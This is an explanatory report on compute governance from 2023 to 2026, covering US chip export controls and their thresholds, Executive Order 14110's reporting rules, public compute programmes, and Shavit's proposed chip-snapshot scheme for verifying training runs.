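# Compute governance from 2023 to 2026: the rules in force, the proposals still in research, and the gaps in verification, enforcement and coordination

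## What compute governance is and what "exploratory" meant

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power and the chips that supply it. Developers need thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, to train a leading AI model, and more to run it for customers. A government has some influence over what developers can build if it knows where those chips are, decides who may buy them, or sets conditions on their use.

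AISafety.info is a website that publishes introductory articles on the risks of advanced AI. In October 2023, its article *What is compute governance?* said that few policies were in place apart from American export controls on advanced chips bound for China, and that "much of the research done in compute governance is exploratory". The November 2024 revision kept both judgements but listed reporting requirements for large training runs in the US and the EU alongside the export controls.

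That sentence makes two claims. "Few policies" is about binding rules, so bills, draft rules and white papers don't count against it. "Exploratory" is about research, and would be false if most ideas in the literature were ready for a legislature to adopt or a chipmaker to build. To check either claim, it helps to give each measure a status: in force (legally binding on the date in question), proposed (published as a bill or draft rule), or at the research stage (described only in papers or prototypes). Some measures are hard to classify. The EU's AI Act was law by November 2024, but its duties for developers of large models began to apply only in August 2025, so the revised article was early in calling them "currently-enforced".

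The answer also depends on how much the term covers. AISafety.info defined compute governance as control over access to the hardware. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a similar definition, which takes in rules on use as well as access. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest treatment of the subject, cast the net wider. They count subsidies for chip factories and free computing time for academics as compute governance too. On their reading "few" was too low even in 2023, since the US and the EU had by then each committed about $50 billion to semiconductor manufacturing. On the narrower reading the sentence looks about right, and that is the fairer test, because it is the definition AISafety.info gave. (The article was not quite consistent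 here. It also listed sponsored compute for safety research among the field's strategies.)

### Why chips, and not data, algorithms or people

An AI model needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled staff. Sastry and colleagues single out compute partly because it matters so much. The compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Developers kept paying for it because models trained with more compute kept getting better. Importance alone would not make compute a good target for regulation, so their argument also relies on chips being physical objects, which regulators know how to deal with.

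Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they sit in buildings the size of several football fields, draw tens of megawatts, and need permits and grid connections. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Determining what a data centre is used for is harder than finding it, because most large ones hold general-purpose machines and a satellite photograph does not show what the chips inside are computing. A determined state could also build one underground.

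Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by cutting the power. They are rival too, meaning that two users cannot run different jobs on the same capacity at the same time. Published data and algorithms have neither property, because copying them costs almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

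Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent. The compute used to train a model can be measured too. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that developers know this figure early in a model's life and that outsiders can verify it, but acknowledges that it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

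Sastry and colleagues grade the inputs as follows. The grades are their own judgement and rest on no formal measurement.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The last column may be the most important for policy. A leading AI chip passes through a handful of companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips, and Samsung had the rest. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make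 nearly all the high-bandwidth memory packaged with the processor. Nvidia, in the US, designs the chips. It had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but that figure excludes rival designs such as Google's TPU. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, later put Nvidia's share of chip sales at around 70%.

A rule that binds one of these firms covers most of the world's leading AI chips, and it need not affect laptops. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The industry's concentration could fade, partly because the rules themselves give a country that cannot buy chips a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

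The most serious objection to compute governance is that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year. BlueDot cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the requirement halves every eight months. If the danger comes from whichever model is most capable at the time, its developers will probably still need enormous clusters, and regulators can still find them. But if it comes from any model above a fixed level of capability, compute controls delay the danger and eventually stop working. Some dangers may come from models that need too little compute for the controls ever to cover them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

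### What a large training run takes

It is worth doing the arithmetic once, because most rules and proposals in the field depend on it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform in training. The usual estimate is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP needed per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

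For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and 1.56 × 10^13 tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta gives.

Converting FLOP into days of training requires a figure for chip speed. An H100 can in principle perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No training run gets near that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% of the peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates that an earlier Llama model reached about 49% on the previous generation of Nvidia chips. An effective speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 40% of the H100's peak,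 falls between these two percentages.

Meta used up to 16,000 H100s. At that useful speed, they deliver a combined 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run takes just under 6 million seconds, or about 70 days. The estimate depends on the assumed speed. At 30% of peak, the same run takes about 93 days, and at 49% it takes about 56.

The example also gives some support to the claim about detectability. Based on the power figures in Sastry and colleagues, 16,000 H100s draw about 20 megawatts, excluding cooling. The run uses about 26 million chip-hours, which would cost about $150 million at their estimated rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour. A developer trying to avoid detection by using only 1,000 chips would need about three years to complete the same run.

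"Mixture of experts" models complicate any rule that relies on the formula. Many recent models use this design, which sends each token through only a fraction of the parameters, and the formula counts only that fraction. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that calls the formula the standard approximation, lists Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Meta's model, which is almost exactly as large and was trained on slightly less text.

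### Where the idea came from, and what governments could do with it

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) criticized most accounts of AI for treating hardware only as a trigger for progress. He argued that hardware also shapes who controls the technology, and that trade and industrial policy directly affect AI because chips cross so many borders. He ended by suggesting that hardware could be used as a policy tool. In 2021, Lennart Heim's series *Transformative AI and Compute* presented compute governance as its own subfield. He explained that compute is appealing to govern because it takes up physical space, uses energy and has a concentrated supply chain. Heim had spent about 300 hours on the work and labelled it somewhere between "exploratory" and "my best guess". In a footnote, he called it somewhat likely that governments would tighten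 export restrictions on AI hardware within the coming decades, and the US did so the following year.

AISafety.info's 2023 article used Heim's early list of strategies: monitor compute, restrict it, and promote good uses of it. The 2024 revision switched to Sastry and colleagues' scheme, which distinguishes three things a government can gain from compute.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. The obvious policy is to require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. Without such a rule, the American government typically learned of a new model when its developer announced it. Cloud companies already hold much of the relevant information because they bill by the chip-hour. A customer who has paid for one million H100-hours cannot have trained a model on the scale of the Llama model above, and the cloud company can tell this without looking at the customer's data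 or code. The drawback is that the regulator's collected reports would be valuable to rival companies and foreign intelligence services.

Allocation means changing who has compute. Export controls deny it to some actors, while the US National AI Research Resource provides it to academics and others outside the large technology companies who could not otherwise afford it. Providing compute is fairly uncontroversial, but it still involves a choice between cloud credits and public machines. Credits with existing cloud companies are quick to hand out but strengthen the firms that already dominate the market, while public machines take years to build and require new institutions.

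Enforcement is stopping or punishing violations, and the proposals for it include changes to the chip itself. One would let each chip exchange data at full speed with a fixed set of approved partners, but only very slowly with anything else. A buyer could then run many small jobs but could not link 16,000 chips for one large one, which would make the limit more precise than a ban on sales. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, that no such chip existed. No one had established how slow the outside connection would have to be, or which legitimate uses the limit would impair.

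So "exploratory" covered quite different situations. Reporting rules needed no new technology and were held back mostly by the absence of a law. Limits built into chips needed years of engineering before a law could require them. Sastry and colleagues, writing four months after AISafety.info's article, described many of their mechanisms as sketches and called technical enforcement "highly speculative". They listed many open problems, including how to put a unique identifier on a chip cheaply, how to verify what a data centre is doing without exposing trade secrets, and which measures would hold up in a pilot study. The nineteen authors, several of them employed by OpenAI, did not agree on which of the ideas, if any, were desirable.

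AISafety.info's second claim therefore has good support from the researchers it described. It also stayed accurate longer for hardware. In an overview written after May 2025, BlueDot still reported that nobody had tested on-chip controls at scale.

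## The rules in force at the end of 2023

On 31 December 2023, American export controls were the only major rules restricting who could have advanced AI chips, apart from general sanctions on countries such as Russia. The Netherlands and Japan controlled some chipmaking machines, but not AI chips. President Biden had signed an executive order two months earlier that would require developers to report very large training runs, but no company had to file a report yet. AISafety.info's description of "few policies" was therefore still accurate.

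### The chip controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the chip controls on 7 October 2022. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own population. The licence requirement applied to every buyer in China, civilian or military.

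From 21 October 2022, an exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange 600 gigabytes or more per second with other chips, counting traffic in both directions and ignoring traffic with ordinary working memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each value in a calculation. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so a chip's speed means little without the bit length. Multiplying speed by bit length gives a score that can be compared across precisions. In BIS's example, a chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

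The transfer rate mattered because the chips in a large training cluster must keep exchanging intermediate results, so slow connections make even fast chips less useful there.

Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a score of 4,992, just over the limit, and the chip's transfer rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS very likely chose the thresholds with this chip in mind. The H100, its successor, was far above both thresholds, with a score of about 15,830 and a transfer rate of 900 gigabytes per second. Exporters could apply for a licence to sell either chip in China, but BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

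The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to get below just one of them. It lowered the transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. They were as fast as the originals at the precisions that matter for AI, and the H800's speed score was more than three times the rule's threshold. The slower connections made large clusters less efficient, but evidently not enough to prevent serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024.

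Besides finished chips, the October 2022 package restricted sales of the equipment that China would need to make advanced chips itself, and it required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping to produce such chips there. BIS also extended the controls to some goods made outside the US with American technology, which was essential because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS added Macau to the controls from 17 January 2023, presumably to close an easy route into mainland China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

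Another part of the package limited how much compute a buyer could assemble in one place. A supplier needed a licence for any item subject to American export law, however ordinary, if it knew that the item was going into a supercomputer in China. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the rule defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, inside 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. At Nvidia's stated peak speed for 64-bit work, about 5,100 A100s would reach the first figure, so a large AI cluster could easily qualify. The rule set a legally binding compute threshold a year before Biden's order, but its weakness was that it depended on what the supplier knew.

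### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a revised rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. According to the BIS press release, the rule removed the transfer rate as a test and restricted chips that exceeded either a speed threshold or a new "performance density" threshold. The full text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), justifies this by citing chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", a description that fits the A800 and H800.

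The old speed score survived under the name total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. One such computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. Multiplying the data-sheet speed by the bit length therefore gives the same score. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

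Data sheets do contain one trap. Nvidia often advertises speeds that assume "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, and these are twice the ordinary figures. The rule uses the ordinary ("dense") speeds. With Nvidia's dense 16-bit speeds, the results are:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia designed for China after the revision.

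Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The rule combined the two measures into an upper and a lower tier. A data-centre chip needed a licence, or an exception from one, if it matched any row of this table:

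| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

If a designer cut the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0, which would keep it in the upper tier. Cutting the A100 into four would reduce each chip's TPP to 1,248, below every TPP threshold in the rule. The density test therefore made the workaround harder but still possible, since a buyer would have to link four times as many chips to get the same performance.

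The A100 and H100 were in the upper tier on TPP alone. So were the A800 and H800, because their slower connections no longer mattered. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was below the 2,400 in the third row, so only the density rows, which depend on chip size, could still apply. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. That is below the 3.2 in the fourth row, so the H20 needed no licence under the chip test.

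| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 passed because its die was so large. If Nvidia had put the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres of silicon, the density would have exceeded 3.2. Nvidia also restored the H100's full transfer rate, which BIS no longer tested, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing speed, so it is poor at training large models, but it is much better at running finished ones, which depends more on memory. Neither version of the rule measured memory speed.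 American policy on H20 sales changed repeatedly from 2025.

BIS relaxed the rules for the lower tier with a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter could notify the bureau of a planned sale to China and go ahead if it raised no objection within 25 days. The exception covered data-centre chips in the lower tier, as well as chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the fastest gaming cards. Slower gaming chips needed neither a licence nor a notification. Sastry and colleagues pointed out in the paper discussed above that consumer chips keep getting faster, so buyers might eventually use them for the purposes that BIS wanted to prevent.

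### Where the controls applied, and what people made of them

The 2022 rule covered China alone at first. The 2023 revision required a licence for sales to several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, largely because chips sold there might end up in China. BIS would normally approve sales to most of these countries and refuse sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

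It would also refuse if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in one of the embargoed countries, even if the chips were going elsewhere. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad and training their models there. The text referred to exports "for an entity" with such a headquarters, wording that later became important for rented chips.

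Both versions applied to exports from the US, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. They didn't limit what a company could train on chips it already had or require anyone to report a training run. For a Chinese developer that had bought many A100s before October 2022, they mainly affected later purchases.

BIS received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, which give some idea of how it worked in practice. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that companies would give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the chip test. Another commenter wanted more time before such rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and on parts for future supercomputers.

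A member of Congress passed on a constituent's more basic worry that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would make the sales that American companies lost. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and was trying to keep these controls focused. That doesn't really answer the objection, because the sales Nvidia loses could help a Chinese competitor even if BIS drew every threshold perfectly.

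The evidence on the effect of the export controls was mixed at the end of 2023. Sastry and colleagues note that China had responded with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking, and that Huawei was selling phones with a fairly advanced Chinese-made processor. Some critics took this as a sign that the US controls were speeding up China's efforts to build its own supply chain. Others replied, correctly, that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022. This makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate, and one phone chip is not enough evidence to settle the question. There were also serious doubts about whether BIS was enforcing the rules well.

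### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require, within 90 days, two kinds of reports.

A "dual-use foundation model" is, roughly, a powerful general-purpose model that could pose serious risks to security. Its developer would have to report current and planned training runs, who held the finished model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the developer protected both from theft. It would also have to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Until the government published testing guidance, those results would cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

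Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public model above the general threshold, but of one that appeared to exceed the biological threshold.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster would also have to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

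The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold depends on numerical precision, which the order did not specify. It would take about 101,000 at the chip's 16-bit speed, or about 51,000 at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model would have reached only a third of the threshold at 8 bits and a sixth at 16 bits.

That run took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so it was also well below the threshold of 10^26 for models. Meta could have passed that threshold on the same chips by running them for about six months at the useful speed assumed earlier. It would then have had to report the model but not the cluster. A developer with 101,000 H100s would reach the model threshold in about 29 days.

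None of this bound a company on 31 December 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to act by 28 January 2024. On 26 January, Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that the administration was still preparing to impose the reporting duty on developers. Three days later, a White House fact sheet announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems.

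Biden also told Commerce to write rules for compute providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity. Providers would have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. By default, that meant a run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. Requiring both conditions made the provider's duty narrower than the developer's. Foreign resellers of American computing capacity would have to pass on the same information.

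A further rule would require these resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details, contact information and IP addresses. Sastry and colleagues trace the idea to proposals for fixing a gap in the October 2022 controls, under which a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one. The provisions covered only foreign customers, so the government would have learned nothing from them about an American start-up renting the same chips.

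The timetable for the provider rules was looser because Commerce only had to propose them, with 90 days for the reporting rule and 180 for the identity checks. Orrick's *White House provides three-month update on its AI executive order* (2024) describes the provider rule as still a draft at the end of January, when the developers' duty was already in place.

Critics also questioned the order's legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act too far. Congress passed that law during the Cold War so that presidents could increase production of goods for national defence, stockpile them and put military orders first. Making a software company disclose its test results is rather different from those uses. The dispute lost most of its importance when President Trump revoked the order on 20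 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### Programmes that supplied or measured compute

Governments put far more effort into getting compute than into restricting it. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 and its European counterpart of 2023 provided the semiconductor subsidies mentioned earlier. The American law bars companies that accept the money from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, but this restriction doesn't affect how anyone uses the chips.

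Other programmes paid for computing time. The American National AI Research Resource was still being planned at the end of 2023. Sastry and colleagues also list its British equivalent, the AI Research Resource, and the EU's EuroHPC supercomputers.

The British programme came out of the Future of Compute Review, an independent panel's report that the UK government published in March 2023. The panel recommended investing in public compute, including the AI Research Resource, but said little about how to govern it. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called this "a significant missed opportunity". They welcomed the investment but found only one short paragraph on the risks of compute-intensive AI, with no recommendations.

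They suggested that users of the public resource should meet stricter conditions as they used more compute, and that academics should get access to companies' finished models as well as to machines. For private companies, they proposed reports on very large training runs, perhaps beginning with a voluntary pilot, and know-your-customer checks by compute providers, like those banks use to prevent money laundering. Biden's order included versions of both measures for private companies that same year. However, the criticism came from a small circle. Four of its five authors, including Sastry and Heim, also co-wrote the long compute governance paper that followed in 2024.

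In early 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a blueprint to help governments measure whether they had enough compute for their AI plans. Few governments had this information at the time. The blueprint recommended looking at how much capacity a country had, how well people could use it and how secure it was. It placed no duty on anyone, and a regulator could not use a national total to find out which company was training what.

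### Whether China or the UK limited compute at home

Neither country appears to have limited how much AI compute domestic companies could own or use. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, covered content, training data and security reviews of services offered to the public. They set no compute threshold and encouraged companies to share computing resources. In October 2023, Chinese ministries published a plan to raise the country's total computing power to more than 300 exaflops (3 × 10^20 operations per second) by 2025.

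The UK decided in a March 2023 white paper to rely on existing regulators and not to introduce an AI law for the time being. Whittlestone and colleagues' proposal for a voluntary reporting pilot also makes sense only if British companies had no duty to report. It is harder to rule out a restriction in a local or unpublished Chinese rule, but nothing in China's national policy at the time suggests one.

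| Instrument | Status on 31 December 2023 | Who was bound | What was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, October 2022, revised October 2023 | In force | Exporters, re-exporters and anyone transferring chips within a covered country | TPP, performance density, data-centre use, destination and the buyer's headquarters |
| American supercomputer control, October 2022 | In force | Suppliers who knew that their goods were for a supercomputer in China | The system's total speed and volume |
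| Executive Order 14110, reports by developers and cluster owners | In force for the Commerce Department only | No company yet | Nothing yet; planned thresholds of 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) and 10^20 operations per second |
| Executive Order 14110, rules for compute providers | Not yet proposed; Commerce had orders to draft them | No company yet | Nothing yet; planned reports on foreign customers' training runs and checks of their identity |
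| US CHIPS Act, 2022 | In force | Companies that accepted subsidies | Expansion of advanced chip production in China |
| UK Future of Compute Review, 2023 | Recommendations to government | Nobody | Nothing |
| OECD blueprint, 2023 | Guidance | Nobody | National compute capacity, if a government chose to measure it |
| Limits on domestic AI compute in China or the UK | None known | Nobody | Nothing |

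## The proposals still at the research stage in 2023

The export controls of 2022 and 2023 governed who could buy a chip. After a sale, BIS had no technical way to tell what the owner was computing or whether the owner still had the chip. In 2023, researchers worked on proposals to fill that gap.

### Shavit's design for checking training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, March 2023) set out the most detailed technical design. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022.) The design was meant to let a government confirm that a company or another government had not secretly trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. Those rules might cap training compute, ban certain training data (such as code that exploits security flaws), or require approval for models that score above some level on a test. Observing a data centre from outside would not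 be enough to confirm compliance, because a harmless model and a dangerous one can run on identical hardware and differ only in code and data.

The design starts on the chip. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread its weights over many chips, and each chip holds an up-to-date piece. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip and copy that piece to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the copy changes, and store the hash where the owner could not alter it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load weights from a harmless model just before each snapshot.

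The developer keeps a "training transcript" containing the run's settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and full snapshots of the weights taken at regular intervals. Training is nearly deterministic, so the same starting point, settings and data produce almost the same weights. Rerunning the training from an honest transcript should therefore reproduce every snapshot almost exactly. The developer gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.

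Inspectors then choose chips at random and, either in the data centre or at a neutral site, check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit wanted physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features, but usually has to damage the chip to do so.

Checking a transcript by repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself. The inspectors would instead pick a few stretches between saved copies of the weights and repeat only those. If W is the developer's saved copy at the end of a stretch and W′ is the result of the repeat, the test is:

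‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance, needed because hardware noise can produce different weights even when the runs are otherwise identical. The repeat would run on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both parties accept, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer would load the real data there, and the cluster would confirm that the data matched the hashes, run the tests and report only a pass or a fail.

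These measures would fail if a developer could keep a secret stock of chips, so Shavit also proposed a directory of who owns each chip. Efficient training requires chips of the 14-nanometre generation or finer, which fewer than two dozen factories could make in 2023. Monitors would count the chips at those factories and track them through packaging to the final owner. The last holder would be responsible for any that went missing on the way.

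### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Suppose a forbidden run uses one in every 1,000 of a company's chips. A randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 0.999, and n chips all miss it with probability 0.999^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run, that probability has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

About 3,000 inspections are therefore enough. The number depends on the share of chips used in the run and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Those 3,000 inspections would cover 3% of the chips at a company with 100,000, or 0.03% of a worldwide stock of 10 million.

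A chip from the run is evidence only if it took a snapshot during the run. Shavit assumes that each chip takes one every ten days on average. The chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot in 30 days is then 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%, so the number of inspections needed rises from 3,000 to about 3,150.

Shavit's general formula combines the two steps. Rearranged to give the total number of inspections over the length of a run, it is:

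N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − [H / (a × T × C)] × [1 − e^(−f × M)])

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H the compute of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips the owner has. The term H / (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time. In the last bracket, f is the number of snapshots per day and M is the number of days between rounds of inspection.

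The table gives some of Shavit's results for a 90% chance of detection, assuming a year-long run on H100s at full speed. The last two rows are projections for larger versions of Chinchilla.

| Run | Training FLOP | H100s needed | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
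| Chinchilla, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to detect because they need more chips. On the same assumptions, a secret run the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would take about 1,200 H100s for a year, and an owner of 100,000 chips would face about 200 inspections. This estimate favors the cheater, because Meta used up to 16,000 chips. If those came from a stock of 100,000, 14 inspections would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

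Using fewer chips for longer would do little to hide a training run. Each inspection would be less likely to detect the run, but there would be more inspections while it lasted. Shavit calculated that the chance of detection falls by less than 5%, even for a run 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time does not help the developer either.

Several companies could collude, each contributing a small part of its stock. Treating all the chips in the world as one stock would address this, but it would take far more inspections. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, the work would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons,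 had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

A snapshot from early in a training run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the legal limit. The formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice H. To enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors have to set H to 5 × 10^25 and do roughly twice as many inspections.

### What the design assumed and what was missing

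The arithmetic was easier than the rest of the proposal. Shavit presented the paper as a high-level design that would work if researchers solved a list of open problems, some of them serious.

The check on training transcripts was still a research proposal in 2023. It builds on "proof of learning", a 2021 method for showing who trained a model, which other researchers had already found ways to fool. Shavit needed a method that was harder to fool, because a cheating developer has the real transcript to work from and might spend more on a convincing forgery than the original run cost. No existing protocol could almost always accept honest transcripts, run within a fixed amount of computing time, and resist every forgery that takes less than some much larger amount of computing time.

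Shavit suggested partial defences. Requiring every run to start from weights generated in a known way would stop a developer from passing off one long run as several short ones. Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. Committing in advance does not work well for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from data its own actions produce during training.

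A more basic problem is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware could not reliably recognise training. Until it could, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them. These exemptions could defeat the scheme. If an owner of 100,000 H100s exempted 10,000 of them, those chips could repeat the Llama 3 run in about 110 days at the useful speed assumed earlier.

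Chipmakers had also already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. Because of these chips, the system could not guarantee detection of training runs below a certain size. On new chips, the firmware would need a way to identify which part of the memory held the weights, and foreign inspectors would need assurance that the chipmaker had not hidden a way to switch the logging off.

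The overhead was also unknown. Taking a snapshot on one chip might delay all the others in the run, and each full copy of the weights might take up terabytes of storage. Developers would have to keep transcripts even for small runs, because a single piece of the weights does not show how large the run was. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, but could not say which was closer to the true figure.

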